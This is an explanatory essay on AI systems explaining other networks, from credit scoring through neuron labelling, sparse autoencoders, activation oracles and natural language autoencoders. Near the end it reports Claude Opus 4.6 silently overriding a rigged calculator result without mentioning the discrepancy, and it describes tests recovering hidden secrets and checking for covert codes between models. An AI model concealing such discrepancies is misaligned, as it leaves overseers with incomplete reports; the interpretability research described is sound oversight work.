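# Using AI systems to explain other neural networks, and what their explanations can prove about credit decisions

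## The proposal, and what an explanation has to do

A neural network is a computer program that learns from past examples how to turn one set of numbers into another. Some lenders and credit bureaus use neural networks to estimate how likely an applicant is to repay a loan. On its page *Explainable AI for Credit Scoring*, the Australian arm of the credit bureau Equifax says its consumer score uses a neural network and helps lenders who must explain their decisions to customers.

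Suppose a lender runs such a network on an applicant with a short credit history. Her cards are close to their limits, she once fell behind on a payment, and several other lenders have recently made inquiries about her. Her score falls below the lender's cut-off, so the lender refuses the loan. In the United States, the law requires the lender to tell her why. Any of those four entries would be a plausible reason, but the score is a single number and does not show which of them lowered it, by how much, or whether some other entry was mostly responsible.

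### Why nobody can read the reason off the network

The network receives her file as a row of numbers, the input variables: the age of her oldest account, the share of her card limits in use, and so on. These go to a first layer of small calculating units called neurons. In a common design, each neuron multiplies every input variable by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes on the total if it is above zero and a zero if it is not:

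activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the input variables, the w's are the weights and b is the constant. A second layer does the same with the outputs of the first, and after one or more such layers a final neuron turns the last layer's outputs into a score. The weights and constants are the network's parameters. Training sets them by repeatedly comparing the network's scores with what past borrowers did and shifting each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After training, the parameters are fixed and are the same for every applicant. The numbers that the neurons pass along are called activations, and they vary with the applicant's file.

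A network with twenty input variables and two layers of 64 and 32 neurons has 3,457 parameters, which would fit on a few sheets of paper, but reading them would not help much. Card use might have a positive weight in one neuron and a negative weight in the next. The effect of either weight on the score depends on the weights in later layers and on whether the neuron's total is above zero for a given applicant, which depends on everything else in the applicant's file.

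*AI FAQS*, a guide for lay readers from the lending research organisation FinRegLab, compares neural networks with logistic regression, the method behind most established underwriting models. Logistic regression amounts to a network with a single layer. Each variable has one weight, so anyone can see whether it raises or lowers the prediction. With more layers, that is no longer easy to see. In FinRegLab's example, a model's three most important intermediate quantities all depend on the applicant's total debt, number of cards and credit score, which makes it very hard to work out how any one of those inputs affects the prediction.

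### Handing the question to another AI system

The proposal is to let a capable AI system study the network and write down why it produced the score it did. The system doing the studying is called the explainer, and the network it studies is called the target model. The explainer is usually a language model, a neural network trained on text, like those behind chatbots. It writes a post-hoc explanation, meaning one produced after the decision by something other than the computation behind it. The lender's network had already scored the applicant, so the refusal would have been the same whatever the explainer wrote.

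One argument for the proposal is that people who inspect neurons by hand cannot keep up with networks of tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. OpenAI gave this reason in 2023, when it had its language model GPT-4 write short descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller language model. By OpenAI's own account, most of the descriptions scored poorly. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, adds in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that inspection is disappointing even where people can manage it, because the vast majority of single neurons in a language model respond to a jumble of words and concepts. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider some automation necessary by now in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

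Newer explainers do more than label neurons. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) examines an agent, a language model that works in a loop, designing experiments on a network's components and revising its hypotheses as results come in. The agent's findings appeared to agree with explanations written by human researchers, but closer examination showed that this agreement hid deeper difficulties in judging such systems at all.

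This work concerns language models, and the argument from scale is weaker for a credit model, because a person can get through 3,457 numbers without an AI system. But the weights still interact in ways that are hard to untangle, and there are still many decisions to explain. A lender that answers applicants at the point of sale needs to produce a separate set of reasons quickly for each person it turns down.

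For lending, the argument from wording is probably the stronger one. Methods for explaining credit models already exist, and the most common return an attribution, which is a list of signed numbers showing how much each input variable pushed a decision up or down. Pratama and Tseng (2026) note in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* that neither loan officers nor applicants read such lists. A language model can turn the list into two sentences for the applicant or a page for an underwriter. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) reports a test in mortgage approval in which expert underwriters and prospective borrowers both preferred the explanations of a specially tuned language model to those of an untuned one, on clarity and trust among other things. The tuned model also made the approval decisions it explained. The result supports the claim that language models can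 write explanations these readers like, but readers' preferences are not evidence that an explanation of another network is true.

Words may also be inadequate for explaining what a neural network does. OpenAI warned that a neuron's behaviour may be too complex to describe briefly, or that the neuron may track something people have no word for. Barez and colleagues report the same concern about internal computations generally. Although a credit model's input variables have names, its neurons may form combinations of them that have no name.

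### What the explainer gets to see

Versions of the proposal differ greatly in the information they give the explainer, and that information limits what the explainer can get right except by luck.

The parameters are the most that a lender could hand over. Together with a plan of the layers, they determine every possible applicant's score, so an explainer that can run calculations could in principle establish general facts, such as that lower card use never lowers an applicant's score. A language model can't establish such facts just by reading the weights as text. It has to run the network, alter parts of it and see what changes. Barez and colleagues say this kind of analysis supports the strongest claims about a model, but is resource-intensive and often incomplete, since an analyst may find one route by which the network produces a result and miss the others.

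Activations are the values a network computes while making one decision. They could show that a certain neuron gives a high number for files that combine a short history with many recent inquiries, and that it gave a high number for the refused applicant. That would be more informative than a list of the entries in her file. But the same neuron may also respond to unrelated files, and finding information at one point in a network does not prove that later layers use it. To show that they do, someone has to change the activation and check whether the score changes.

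An explainer that sees only inputs and outputs can still resubmit the applicant's file with one entry changed and compare the scores. This shows which entries matter, but not how the model computes the score. Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical behaviour may produce it in radically different ways. This limitation matters less to the applicant than it might seem, because she wants to know which of her entries made the difference, and that is a question about inputs and outputs.

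Her position is much worse if the explainer receives only her file and the word "refused", and can't run the network again. The explainer then has almost no information about this particular network. A language model will still produce reasons, because its training text contains a lot about why lenders refuse people.

Finally, the explainer may receive another method's numbers, typically an attribution. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) separates two roles for the language model. As a translator, it has to preserve a ranking of input variables that another method supplies. As an autonomous explainer, it has to infer the ranking without being shown it. A translator's text depends on the numbers it receives, which can be unreliable. Barez and colleagues note that different attribution methods can give substantially different accounts of the same prediction,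 and that some are insensitive to the parameters of the model they are meant to explain. Pratama and Tseng accordingly treat an attribution as evidence about a model rather than a transcript of it.

### Convincing and true

Researchers distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it represents what the target model did on a given input, from its plausibility, which is how convincing a reader finds it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued for this distinction in a field that often blurred it, and defined faithfulness as accuracy about the model's true reasoning process. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, refer instead to the model's behaviour for a particular input. The difference between reasoning and behaviour matters if two networks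 give every applicant the same score by different calculations. An account of which entries affected the score could then be accurate about the behaviour of both networks without describing how either worked.

An explanation can be plausible but unfaithful. The explainer might write that the lender refused the applicant because her past delinquency suggests she may miss payments, and most loan officers would accept that. But if deleting the delinquency from her file never changes the network's score, whatever the other entries are, then it played no part in the refusal. A reader couldn't tell this from the explanation's wording. A faithful explanation can also seem implausible. If her score had dropped because she recently paid off a loan, a faithful explanation would have to include that, even though it would look like a mistake.

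Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people's opinions of an explanation should have no place in a test of its faithfulness, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. That seems right, and it still allows checks like the deleted delinquency, which depend on the network's output rather than on what sounds reasonable to the reader. They also say that a separate text generator, which learns from human-written explanations and then comments on another model's decisions, can be plausible but comes with no guarantee of faithfulness. Their description, written in 2020, fits present-day language models rather well. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) attribute language models' tendency to give plausible explanations to their training on enormous amounts of human writing and then on human feedback, both of which favour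 text that people find coherent. They studied language models explaining their own answers, but a language model that explains another network has had the same training.

A confabulation is a specific claim in an explanation that nothing in the target model or its input supports. If the explainer mentioned a bankruptcy that isn't in the applicant's file, anyone with the file could catch it. An invented effect of a real delinquency is harder to spot. Pratama and Tseng document something close to this in their own credit system. They gave a small language model the main attributions for one applicant, and it described three factors as raising the risk when the attributions had them lowering it. This doesn't prove a confabulation, because the attributions only estimate what the credit model did. But the language model was supposed to put the attributions into words, and it got them wrong in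 prose that read well. Pratama and Tseng argue that this fluency makes such errors dangerous.

An explanation probably can't be perfectly faithful. If it is short enough to read, it leaves out most of the computation, so it will be misleading for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore prefer to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given use. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats usefulness to the reader as an additional quality, which an explanation may lack even when it is faithful and plausible. To judge whether an explanation is faithful enough or useful, we need to know who will read it.

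### Who has to use it

The applicant needs a few reasons she can understand, and they have to be the ones that affected the decision. She may want to correct an error in her file or improve her chances next time. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* (2021) includes cases in which explanations of machine-learning credit scores completely misled a consumer about which way to move to raise the score. Even a faithful reason may be of little use to her if it is a short credit history, which only time will lengthen. She can't check any of the reasons she is given, because she has only her own file and one outcome and can't run the network again.

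The lender's own model reviewers, by contrast, have the network and its training data and can test both as much as they like. They are interested in a single refusal mainly as a sample of the model's behavior. They want to know how the model performs for particular groups of applicants and what would make it perform worse in a bad economy, both of which FinRegLab lists among regulators' concerns. An explainer that is sometimes wrong can still be useful to them, because a hint about a suspicious variable takes little work to follow up. They do have to watch for errors that repeat. Barez and colleagues warn that an automated explainer can make the same systematic mistake in everything it analyses, whereas several human analysts would at least make different ones.

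An outside auditor has to find out whether the reasons in the lender's letters are the real ones, without relying on either the lender or the explainer. Barez and colleagues advise regulators to treat an automated explanation as weak evidence until a human or causal check has confirmed it, and to require recorded versions and reproducible results. The auditor therefore needs material that the applicant would not, such as the exact model that scored her and a way to rerun it on her file. The lender may be reluctant to supply it. Post-hoc explanations leave room for choice, and Shanklin and colleagues note that whoever provides them can choose one that is difficult to contest.

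## Language models that describe the parts of a network

An explainer that can see activations might begin by describing what a single neuron responds to. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) developed a way to generate and score such descriptions in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, an OpenAI project that described every neuron in GPT-2. Both models used in the project are now old, but most later methods use its procedure or try to fix it.

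### OpenAI's 2023 method

GPT-2 reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each neuron produces one activation per token. According to *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), the researchers ran 50,000 passages through GPT-2 and kept the 20 on which each neuron was most active. They gave GPT-4 these passages as a list of tokens with the neuron's activation beside each one, rescaled to run from 0 to 10. GPT-4 then wrote a short description of what seemed to activate the neuron.

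GPT-4 can produce a plausible description for almost any such list, so the researchers tested how well each description could be used to predict the neuron's activations. They gave the description and some text, without activations, to a second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, which predicted the neuron's activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

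Suppose GPT-4 has described a neuron as responding to "words about borrowing and repaying", and the test text is "She repaid the loan late". The numbers in this example are invented.

| Token | Real activation | Predicted activation | Real minus average | Predicted minus average | Product of the two differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She | 0 | 0 | −3 | −3 | 9 |
| repaid | 4 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
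| the | 0 | 0 | −3 | −3 | 9 |
| loan | 9 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| late | 2 | 0 | −1 | −3 | 3 |

Both columns of activations average 3. The products add up to 50, the squared differences of the real activations to 56, and those of the predictions to 68. The score is therefore

r = 50 / √(56 × 68) ≈ 0.81

A score of 1 would mean that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real values, and a score of 0 would mean that they are no help. Halving every prediction would not change the score, because correlation does not depend on scale. A score of 0.81 is excellent by OpenAI's standards, although the simulator picked the wrong token as the strongest and missed "late" entirely.

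Few real descriptions scored well. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the average score as 0.151 and notes that scores in most layers clustered near zero. More than 1,000 descriptions, well under 1% of the total, reached 0.8, but OpenAI conceded that most of those neurons were not very interesting. People still wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did. Scores also fell in GPT-2's deeper layers and dropped steeply for larger target models. This was a problem because the work was automated to cope with the size of modern models.

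More capable explainers raised the scores only slowly. A side experiment suggested that part of the problem was trying to describe single neurons. The researchers started with a random weighted combination of neurons in one layer, had GPT-4 describe it, and adjusted the weights to bring the combination's activations closer to the simulator's predictions, then repeated the process. Atkinson and Feucht report that the resulting combinations in layer 10 scored 0.718 on average, against 0.147 for single neurons in that layer. This suggests that there are describable patterns that no single neuron contains, but it doesn't prove that GPT-2 uses these combinations, because the search favoured ones that are easy to describe.

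### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a language model has many more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each one as a pattern across several neurons, and these patterns overlap.

A layer with two neurons could represent three concepts by encoding cats as the activations (1, 0), contracts as (0, 1) and comets as (0.7, 0.7). The first neuron would respond to both cats and comets, so it would be hard to describe on its own. The two activations together distinguish the concepts, unless a text is about both cats and contracts. Then the sum, (1, 1), looks like a strong signal for comets. This scheme can still work in a network because most passages involve only a few of the concepts it represents.

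Each of these patterns is a direction in the network's activations. A direction that responds to a recognisable kind of content is what researchers call a feature. To find features, they train a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites one layer's activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original activations from that list. In its basic form, with h for the layer's activations and f for the long list, it computes

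f = max(0, E·h + b)

ĥ = D·f + c

and training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following quantity small:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations ĥ. The second is a penalty for every non-zero entry in f, weighted by λ. In the two-neuron layer, the autoencoder could rebuild (0.7, 0.7) as 0.7 of cats plus 0.7 of contracts, for a penalty of 1.4λ. Using a separate entry for comets reduces the penalty to about λ, so training favours that solution.

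The entries in a sparse autoencoder come without names. To name one, someone has to look at the texts in which it is active and work out what they have in common. A sparse autoencoder for one layer of a modest language model can have over 100,000 entries.

### Describing features by the million

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source pipeline for this job, built mostly at the research group EleutherAI. The researchers ran 10 million tokens of web text through two openly available language models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and recorded when each feature was active. For each feature, they then gave 40 short passages with the active tokens marked to a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, which wrote a description. They put the cost of describing a million features at $200.

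Checking the descriptions costs much more than writing them. With Llama 3.1 70B as the simulator, OpenAI's test would cost about $18,700 per 100,000 features in its plain version and $3,600 in a faster one. Paulo and colleagues therefore had the scoring model answer easier questions instead of predicting exact activations. In detection, which costs $588 per 100,000 features, the model reads the description and a passage and answers yes or no to whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, which costs $676, the model reads a passage with particular tokens marked and answers whether they fit the description. A third test costs about $50 and uses a small model to measure how similar the description is to each passage.

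Fuzzing was cheaper than OpenAI's simulation and agreed better with human judgment. When people rated 81 descriptions against the texts, the rank correlation with their ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation, 0.59 for detection and only 0.32 for the $50 test.

The feature was active in half the passages in the detection and fuzzing tests, so a scorer that guessed would be right about half the time. The table gives the median share of correct answers.

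| What the explainer described | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Features paired with random descriptions | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Neurons of Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Neurons of Gemma 2 9B | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Features of Gemma 2 9B (131,000 in the layer) | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Features of Llama 3.1 8B (262,000 in the layer) | 0.81 | 0.83 |

Features are clearly easier to describe than neurons, even though the pipeline favored the neurons by counting only the 32 most active ones on each token. An autoencoder with random, untrained weights scored about 0.55, so the gain comes from what the autoencoder learns in training. The choice of explainer mattered less. On the Gemma features, descriptions by Llama 3.1 70B, by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by a person all scored about 0.75. The person's descriptions scored no higher than the models' descriptions, which suggests that many of these features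 don't have a short, accurate description.

Someone who searched ordinary text using a description with a score of 0.75 would find mostly false alarms, because most features are active in fewer than one in a thousand places. If the description led to the right answer for 75% of active passages and 75% of inactive ones, and the feature was active in one passage in a thousand, only about one in 300 of the passages it picked out would contain the feature.

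### Choosing among many guesses, and running experiments

The research organisation Transluce returned to neurons, which need no autoencoder, and focused on improving the descriptions. Choi and colleagues described all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. For each neuron, a language model trained on earlier high-scoring descriptions wrote 25 candidates, and the researchers kept the one with the best simulation score. One neuron shows why it helps to have several candidates. It was active on the letters "ab" in words such as "LAB", "CAB" and "stab". A candidate that listed such fragments scored 0.86. Another said that the neuron responded to mentions of stability and reliability, which sounds more like a concept a network might represent, but it scored 0.08.

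The whole job cost about 4.6 cents per neuron. On 100 randomly chosen neurons, the machine's descriptions scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's scored 0.55, reversing OpenAI's finding of the year before. The comparison wasn't quite even, because the expert tried about three descriptions per neuron while the machine tried 25, and the simulator had been trained on machine-written descriptions. With a simulator that had no such training, the machine's descriptions still scored higher, but the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34. Choi and colleagues warn that a trained simulator may pick up links between wording and activations that a human reader would not see.

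All these explainers work from texts already collected, so they can't test how a neuron responds to a text outside the collection. MAIA, a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for studying networks that process images, can make its own test images. In Atkinson and Feucht's description, a language model gets a question about a neuron and a set of tools. It can look up the images that activate the neuron most, generate new images from a written prompt, or edit an existing one. If the neuron responds to a photograph of a dog on a beach, for instance, the model can remove the dog, check whether the activation drops, and use the result to plan its next experiment.

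MAIA's developers tested it on artificial neurons whose behaviour they had designed, so they knew the right answer in advance. Human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to those of an earlier system that did no experiments, and slightly preferred them to human-written ones. In another test, MAIA picked out neurons that recognised dog breeds regardless of the background. A simple classifier using only those neurons did better on new images than one using all the neurons. This result is more persuasive than the judges' preferences because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the wording.

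More recent systems divide the work among several agents. *NeuronScope* (2026) addresses neurons with several meanings. One agent proposes broad descriptions, others split them into separate meanings and group these, and a last one revises each description against the neuron's real activations. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), one agent extracts features with a sparse autoencoder and another explains them, while a coordinator runs the whole sequence without human approval at each step. More autonomous systems still need a reliable test of their findings, and agreement with those of human researchers has already proved to be a poor one.

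The 2023 method is still in use. On Neuronpedia, a public database of features, GPT-4o mini labeled one feature of Llama 3.1 8B "instances of the word 'description' or its variations", using OpenAI's original format of tokens paired with activations.

### Descriptions that score well and are wrong

The early simulation scores can miss errors in a description. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is described as responding to "the years 2000 and 2001". The score is based on ten passages, the five in which the neuron is most active and five random ones. The five most active all contain "2000", so they fit the description, and only a random passage containing "2001" could expose the mistake. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of drawing at least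 one in five is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so this half-wrong description will nearly always get a perfect score.

Huang and colleagues then tested 300 of the descriptions that had scored 0.8 or more. For each, they had a language model list words the description covers, put these in sentences, and checked whether the neuron was active. They also searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and checked whether the description covered them. The neuron responded to 64% of what its description covered (the precision), and the description covered 50% of what the neuron responded to (the recall). A neuron labeled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia. Even within this top group, higher scores on OpenAI's test were not associated with better results on Huang and colleagues' test.

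One response is to choose the examples better. Paulo and colleagues found that an explainer shown only the strongest activations writes descriptions that are too narrow. It described one feature as the concept of a buffer that separates or protects things. When the explainer was given examples from the whole range of activations, its description also covered "buff" and "Buffy", and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. But the wider sample can obscure a clear pattern. For a feature that responds to food, and often leftovers, it led to a useless description about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54, compared with 0.89 for the description from the narrower sample.

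Testing descriptions on inactive as well as active passages catches many that are too broad, but randomly chosen inactive passages are an easy test. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad, but few random passages contain "stop", so the test will rarely expose the error. A harder test would use passages that activate similar features. Paulo and colleagues cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of descriptions could not be used to distinguish a feature from its close neighbours.

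Some of the error comes from the ambiguity of ordinary language. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". Huang and colleagues ask whether this description covers all Italian food or just the ingredients of pizza. Two people could test it and reasonably disagree about the result. Huang and colleagues think a programming language might be a better medium, but this would give up the ease of reading that made words attractive.

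In their most damaging test, Huang and colleagues checked whether GPT-4's descriptions identify neurons that cause GPT-2's answers. GPT-2 completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If some neurons carry the year, replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers made such swaps for numbers, verbs, places and expressions of time, using the descriptions to choose the neurons. On most tasks, the swaps worked about as often as swaps of randomly chosen neurons. Swaps worked much better when the researchers ignored the descriptions and chose the neurons whose activations tracked the relevant words most closely. They found no single neuron that could change the answer on its own in any task.

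That result came from 2023 descriptions of an old model's neurons. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, tested features instead, in a small version of GPT-2. He used sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", where the right next word is "Anna", and found features that responded strongly to particular names. The model's preference for the right name averaged 3.7, and removing one of these features reduced it by about 0.7. With fifteen removed at once, the model still got 98% of the sentences right. The features that responded most selectively to a name also tended to have less effect on the answer. This is one independent researcher's work on one narrow task, but like the earlier result, it suggests that a feature can have an accurate label and little effect on what the model does.

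A feature may also be easier to describe by its effects than by what activates it. Paulo and colleagues found one whose inputs formed no simple pattern, but strengthening it made the model write words related to reputation. To score a description of a feature's effects, they strengthen the feature, let the model write, and check whether the resulting text raises the probability that another language model assigns to the description. Features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test than the rest. Some features that looked unexplainable by their inputs may therefore be explainable by their effects.

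### From naming a part to explaining a decision

Even a perfect set of labels would not explain a decision. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might cause later layers to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might count sentences, and the description "full stops" fits both. Choi and colleagues say their descriptions cover what a model represents, not how it reaches a decision.

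To connect these labels to a decision, researchers trace the chain of parts that affect one another on a given input, which they call a circuit. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace circuits of neurons and find that they can be fairly small. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a language model matched its verbs to their subjects. When a model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city, the researchers found small groups of neurons that identified the state, and altering those groups changed the model's answer. They also conclude that neurons give as sparse an account of a model's behaviour as autoencoder features do. This is compatible with the poor scores of neurons in the EleutherAI tests, because a small group of neurons can control an answer even if each of them is hard to describe.

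This is the most promising work on parts, since it supports claims about a particular answer with interventions. But the tasks are small and have known right answers, and nobody would read an explanation that covers even a hundred neurons. Some newer explainers don't list the parts and instead translate a whole set of activations into text.

A credit network is small enough that part of the problem disappears. In the network with layers of 64 and 32 neurons, the final neuron adds up the 32 activations before it, each multiplied by a weight:

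total = v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + v₃₂a₃₂ + c

Each of the 32 neurons therefore contributes exactly v times a to the refused applicant's total, which can be calculated without an AI system. But a description of the neuron that lowered her total most wouldn't establish why she was refused. The description might be "a short credit history with many recent inquiries", which fits her, though the same neuron might also respond to cards close to their limits, which she also has. To find out which of her entries activated the neuron, someone would have to change them one at a time and measure its activation, and they could just as easily measure her score instead.

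## Language models that translate activations into text

A label describes one neuron or feature at a time. Newer explainers take as input everything a layer computes at one token, which in a large language model is a row of several thousand numbers. Researchers in this area call the whole row an activation. Some of these explainers answer questions about the activation, and others write an open-ended description of it.

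### Asking questions about an activation

In 2024, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt proposed training a language model to take activations as input and answer questions about them in plain English, a task they called LatentQA. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) widened the training and tested the resulting explainers, which they call activation oracles, on problems unlike those in the training data.

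An activation oracle starts as a copy of the target model. The researchers run the target model on a text and record its activations at one layer. They then give the oracle a question with one placeholder for each activation, such as "? ? ? Is this a positive review?" After the oracle's second layer, they add each recorded activation to the numbers at its placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · (v / ‖v‖)

Here v is the recorded activation, h is what the oracle has computed at the placeholder, and ‖h‖ is the length of h (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The formula rescales v to the length of h, so activations from different layers enter the oracle at a similar strength. The oracle then writes its answer without ever receiving the target model's input text.

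Training needs questions with known answers, which Karvonen and colleagues took from three sources. The original LatentQA data pairs conversations in which the target model was instructed to behave in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate, with questions about those instructions. Seven existing datasets supplied yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true. The last source was ordinary text, and the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the ones whose activations it received. This task needs no labels, so researchers can create as many examples as they like.

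The full set had about a million examples. Training an 8-billion-parameter model took 10 hours of computing on one high-end graphics processor, and training a 70-billion-parameter model took 90 hours on a newer type. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports about 36 hours for a more recent 27-billion-parameter model. All these oracles explain models of their own kind, whose activations have the right number of entries. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) adds a module that converts the activations of an image-generating network so that the method can be used on it. A credit network would need something similar.

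One test comes from the word game Taboo. Earlier researchers had trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without stating it. Karvonen and colleagues ran these versions on prompts that didn't contain the word, passed the activations to the oracle and asked it for the word. The oracle, trained only on activations from the original Gemma, was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. The margin was smaller in a test with secret instructions, at 59% against 52%. On one of the three secret-keeping tests, the oracle did worse than having the model continue a sentence that begins "The secret is", a method that needs no activations.

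The oracle could also compare two models. Karvonen and colleagues took a model given extra training on risky financial advice, ran it and the original on the same harmless text, and gave the oracle the difference between their activations. The oracle's answers were enough for an auditing agent to work out what the extra training had been about. A specialised method did equally well but needed tuning for each case.

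The oracle still missed the secret word about four times in five. It had not been trained to express doubt, so it often answered with little evidence. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, partly blame the LatentQA questions. Many of the answers are hard to find in the activations, so training on them may reward guessing.

Bauer and colleagues had a language model write the replacement questions. It split the target model's written reasoning into two parts and wrote a question about the second part that was hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. They also gave the oracle activations from five neighbouring layers, trained it on text that the target model had written, and doubled the strength at which they added the activations. With all these changes, the overall score on their own tests,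 adjusted for guessing, rose from 0.244 to 0.435. The new questions alone raised it to 0.310. Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal, but the new oracle's answers were less vague and contained fewer invented details.

The researchers also describe a simple way to reduce invented answers. On a version of the secret-word test, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When they asked ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight responses agreed, 94.3% of the kept answers were right, but they kept an answer in only 19.4% of cases. The method is worthwhile if most questions can go unanswered, but it doesn't help with a mistake that the oracle makes every time.

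For a single narrow question, a linear probe, the usual alternative to an oracle, may be enough. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the activation's entries that researchers fit to one yes-or-no question. The oracles that Bauer and colleagues trained on narrow tasks could match linear probes but never clearly beat them. The advantage of an oracle is that researchers can ask it new questions without preparing for each one.

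### Rebuilding an activation from its description

Somebody still has to think of the question to ask an oracle. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a design from Anthropic that needs no question. It works like a sparse autoencoder, except that it rewrites the activation as a few short paragraphs of English instead of a list of numbers.

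A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, consists of two language models, both adapted from the target model. The verbalizer receives a single activation where a word would normally go and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and produces a row of numbers that should be as close as possible to the original activation.

When the researchers started with plain copies of the target model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense. They therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list what a language model might be "thinking about" at the point where each snippet ended. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. The main training then repeats four steps:

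1. Run the target model on some text and record an activation, h.
2. Have the verbalizer write several descriptions of h.
3. Have the reconstructor turn each description into a rebuilt activation, ĥ, and compute the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖².
4. Adjust the verbalizer so that descriptions with small errors become more likely, and adjust the reconstructor to reduce its errors.

A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style of the summaries. Apart from that, the only goal is a small average error. To report how well this works, the researchers compare the error with that of a system that ignores its input and always answers with the average activation, h̄. The result is the fraction of variance explained:

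FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Suppose there are only two texts and each activation has only two entries. The numbers are invented.

| Text | h | ĥ | ‖h − ĥ‖² | ‖h − h̄‖² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About a car loan | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| A soup recipe | (0, 1) | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The average activation h̄ is (0.5, 0.5). The rebuilt activations have an average error of 0.14 and the constant answer has an average error of 0.50, so

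FVE = 1 − 0.14 / 0.50 = 0.72

An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVE of 0 means the descriptions did not help. After learning from the summaries, an NLA typically scored 0.3 to 0.4. By the end of training, the NLAs for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so their reconstructions still missed 20% to 40% of the variation between activations.

The two models could have developed a code in which the wording carries information that a human reader can't see. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. These changes lowered the FVE only slightly, which suggests that the reconstructor mostly uses the ordinary meaning of the words. Removing statements that contradicted each other lowered it much more, so at least some of those statements carried information.

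NLAs take a lot of computation to train and run. Raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 for the open model Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. A trained NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so the researchers consider it impractical to run one on every token of a long conversation.

### What the method found in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" in the user's message, and the model still answered in Russian after the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.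 They later found such training data. This is their best example because the descriptions led to a specific guess that the researchers could confirm without an NLA.

Opus 4.6 also sometimes ignored the results of its tools. The researchers gave it a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. According to the descriptions, it had worked out the answer before using the calculator and then relied on its own result. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature affects an answer, and found that the model's earlier result had a stronger effect than the calculator's.

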